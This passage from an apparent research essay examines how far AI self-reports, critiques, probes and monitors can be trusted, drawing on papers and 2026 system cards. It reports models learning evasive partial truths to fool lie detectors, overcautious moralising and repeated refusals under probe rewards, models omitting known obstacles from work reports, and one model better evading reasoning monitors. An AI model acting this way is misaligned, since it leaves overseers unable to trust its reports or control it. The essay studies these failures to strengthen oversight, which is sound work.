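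However, fitting a new probe requires labelled examples. These are easy to get for harmful requests or forbidden files, where people know what to look for. For flaws that people overlook, there may be no labels to fit a new probe with, and no way to notice that the old one has failed.

If the score is used only as a reward, the model can still learn to write text that scores well for the wrong reasons. In long runs, Fel and colleagues' models began to produce moralising passages and repeated refusals. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, found that some models trained with a lie detector learned to use evasive wording and partial truths, which the detector rated as less likely to be lies. They concluded that such training is safest with an accurate detector and a strong penalty for drifting from an honest model.

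A probe may be more useful for deciding when to ask for a correction. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reward a model for correcting or retracting its false claims, which reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer false claims to begin with, and the rest came from the corrections and retractions.

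This is a reason to keep at least one probe out of training and use it to choose outputs for review. The same applies to critics and discriminators. A held-back check can still become less accurate as the model changes, but training doesn't push the model directly towards outputs the check fails to flag.

### Scores that nobody can check

People can't check a bare score from a discriminator or probe the way they can check a critique. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a common security hole that no expert has discovered. People who label programs as safe or unsafe will label those with this hole as safe, and a discriminator trained on those labels will learn to approve them. A critic might instead describe the hole in a way that people can verify, even though none of them would have found it.

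A critique can show the people who supervise the model where they are wrong, whereas a discriminator trained on their judgements tends to repeat their mistakes. This is a strong reason to keep asking for critiques even where a discriminator is more accurate. Critiques don't help, though, with flaws that the critic leaves out or can't explain.

### What developers do in practice

Recent documents from Anthropic suggest that the company collects its models' accounts of themselves but relies mainly on other evidence. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), which describes how Anthropic tested the model, includes interviews with it as part of a welfare assessment. In assessing the model's behaviour, Anthropic also looked for things that a self-report might leave out. It estimated how often the model suspects it is being tested but does not say so, and compared the internals of different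 models.

In its card for Claude Opus 5, also from 2026, Anthropic reports "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. In interviews, the concern the model raised most often was that its reports about itself might be unreliable. This warning is sensible, but it is also a self-report, so it shouldn't count for much without the evidence from testing.

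A company can also set out its evidence as a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a similar structure. Its case on misalignment consists of numbered claims, for example that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that certain kinds of harm would probably be mitigated. The supporting evidence includes experience with earlier models, analysis of how the company trained the current ones, and an alignment assessment. The report also covers automated monitoring, reviews of code changes, and sandboxing, which restricts what a model can reach.

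The reliability of a model's account of itself is not one of the report's main claims. The report does include a two-page section or so, "Claude's review of this risk assessment", after the overall assessment of risk. This placement seems right, since it suggests that the review is an extra check on a finished argument and not part of its foundation. People can verify any mistake Claude finds in the argument, but a review that finds no mistakes adds little support, particularly since the argument is about Claude models.

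Incidents have had a clearer effect on Anthropic's conclusions. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, three weeks later, kept the estimate at "low" and referred back to the August report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the estimate was still "low" for the models Anthropic released in November.

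OpenAI has reported a problem much closer to the critique gap. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the company's system card for those two models, also from November 2026. The models performed about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The quoted passage doesn't explain how OpenAI established that the models knew about the obstacles. If its test was sound, these current models left recognised problems out of their reports on realistic work, and were more likely to do so than the earlier model.

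The same card reports that, in at least some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Those monitors are one of the main checks a developer has on a model's own report. Mowshowitz thinks monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape when they see the model's actions as well as its reasoning. For routine work, a reviewer can compare the model's report with a record of the commands it ran and the errors it received. This would reveal some obstacles the report omitted, even if the reasoning omitted them too.
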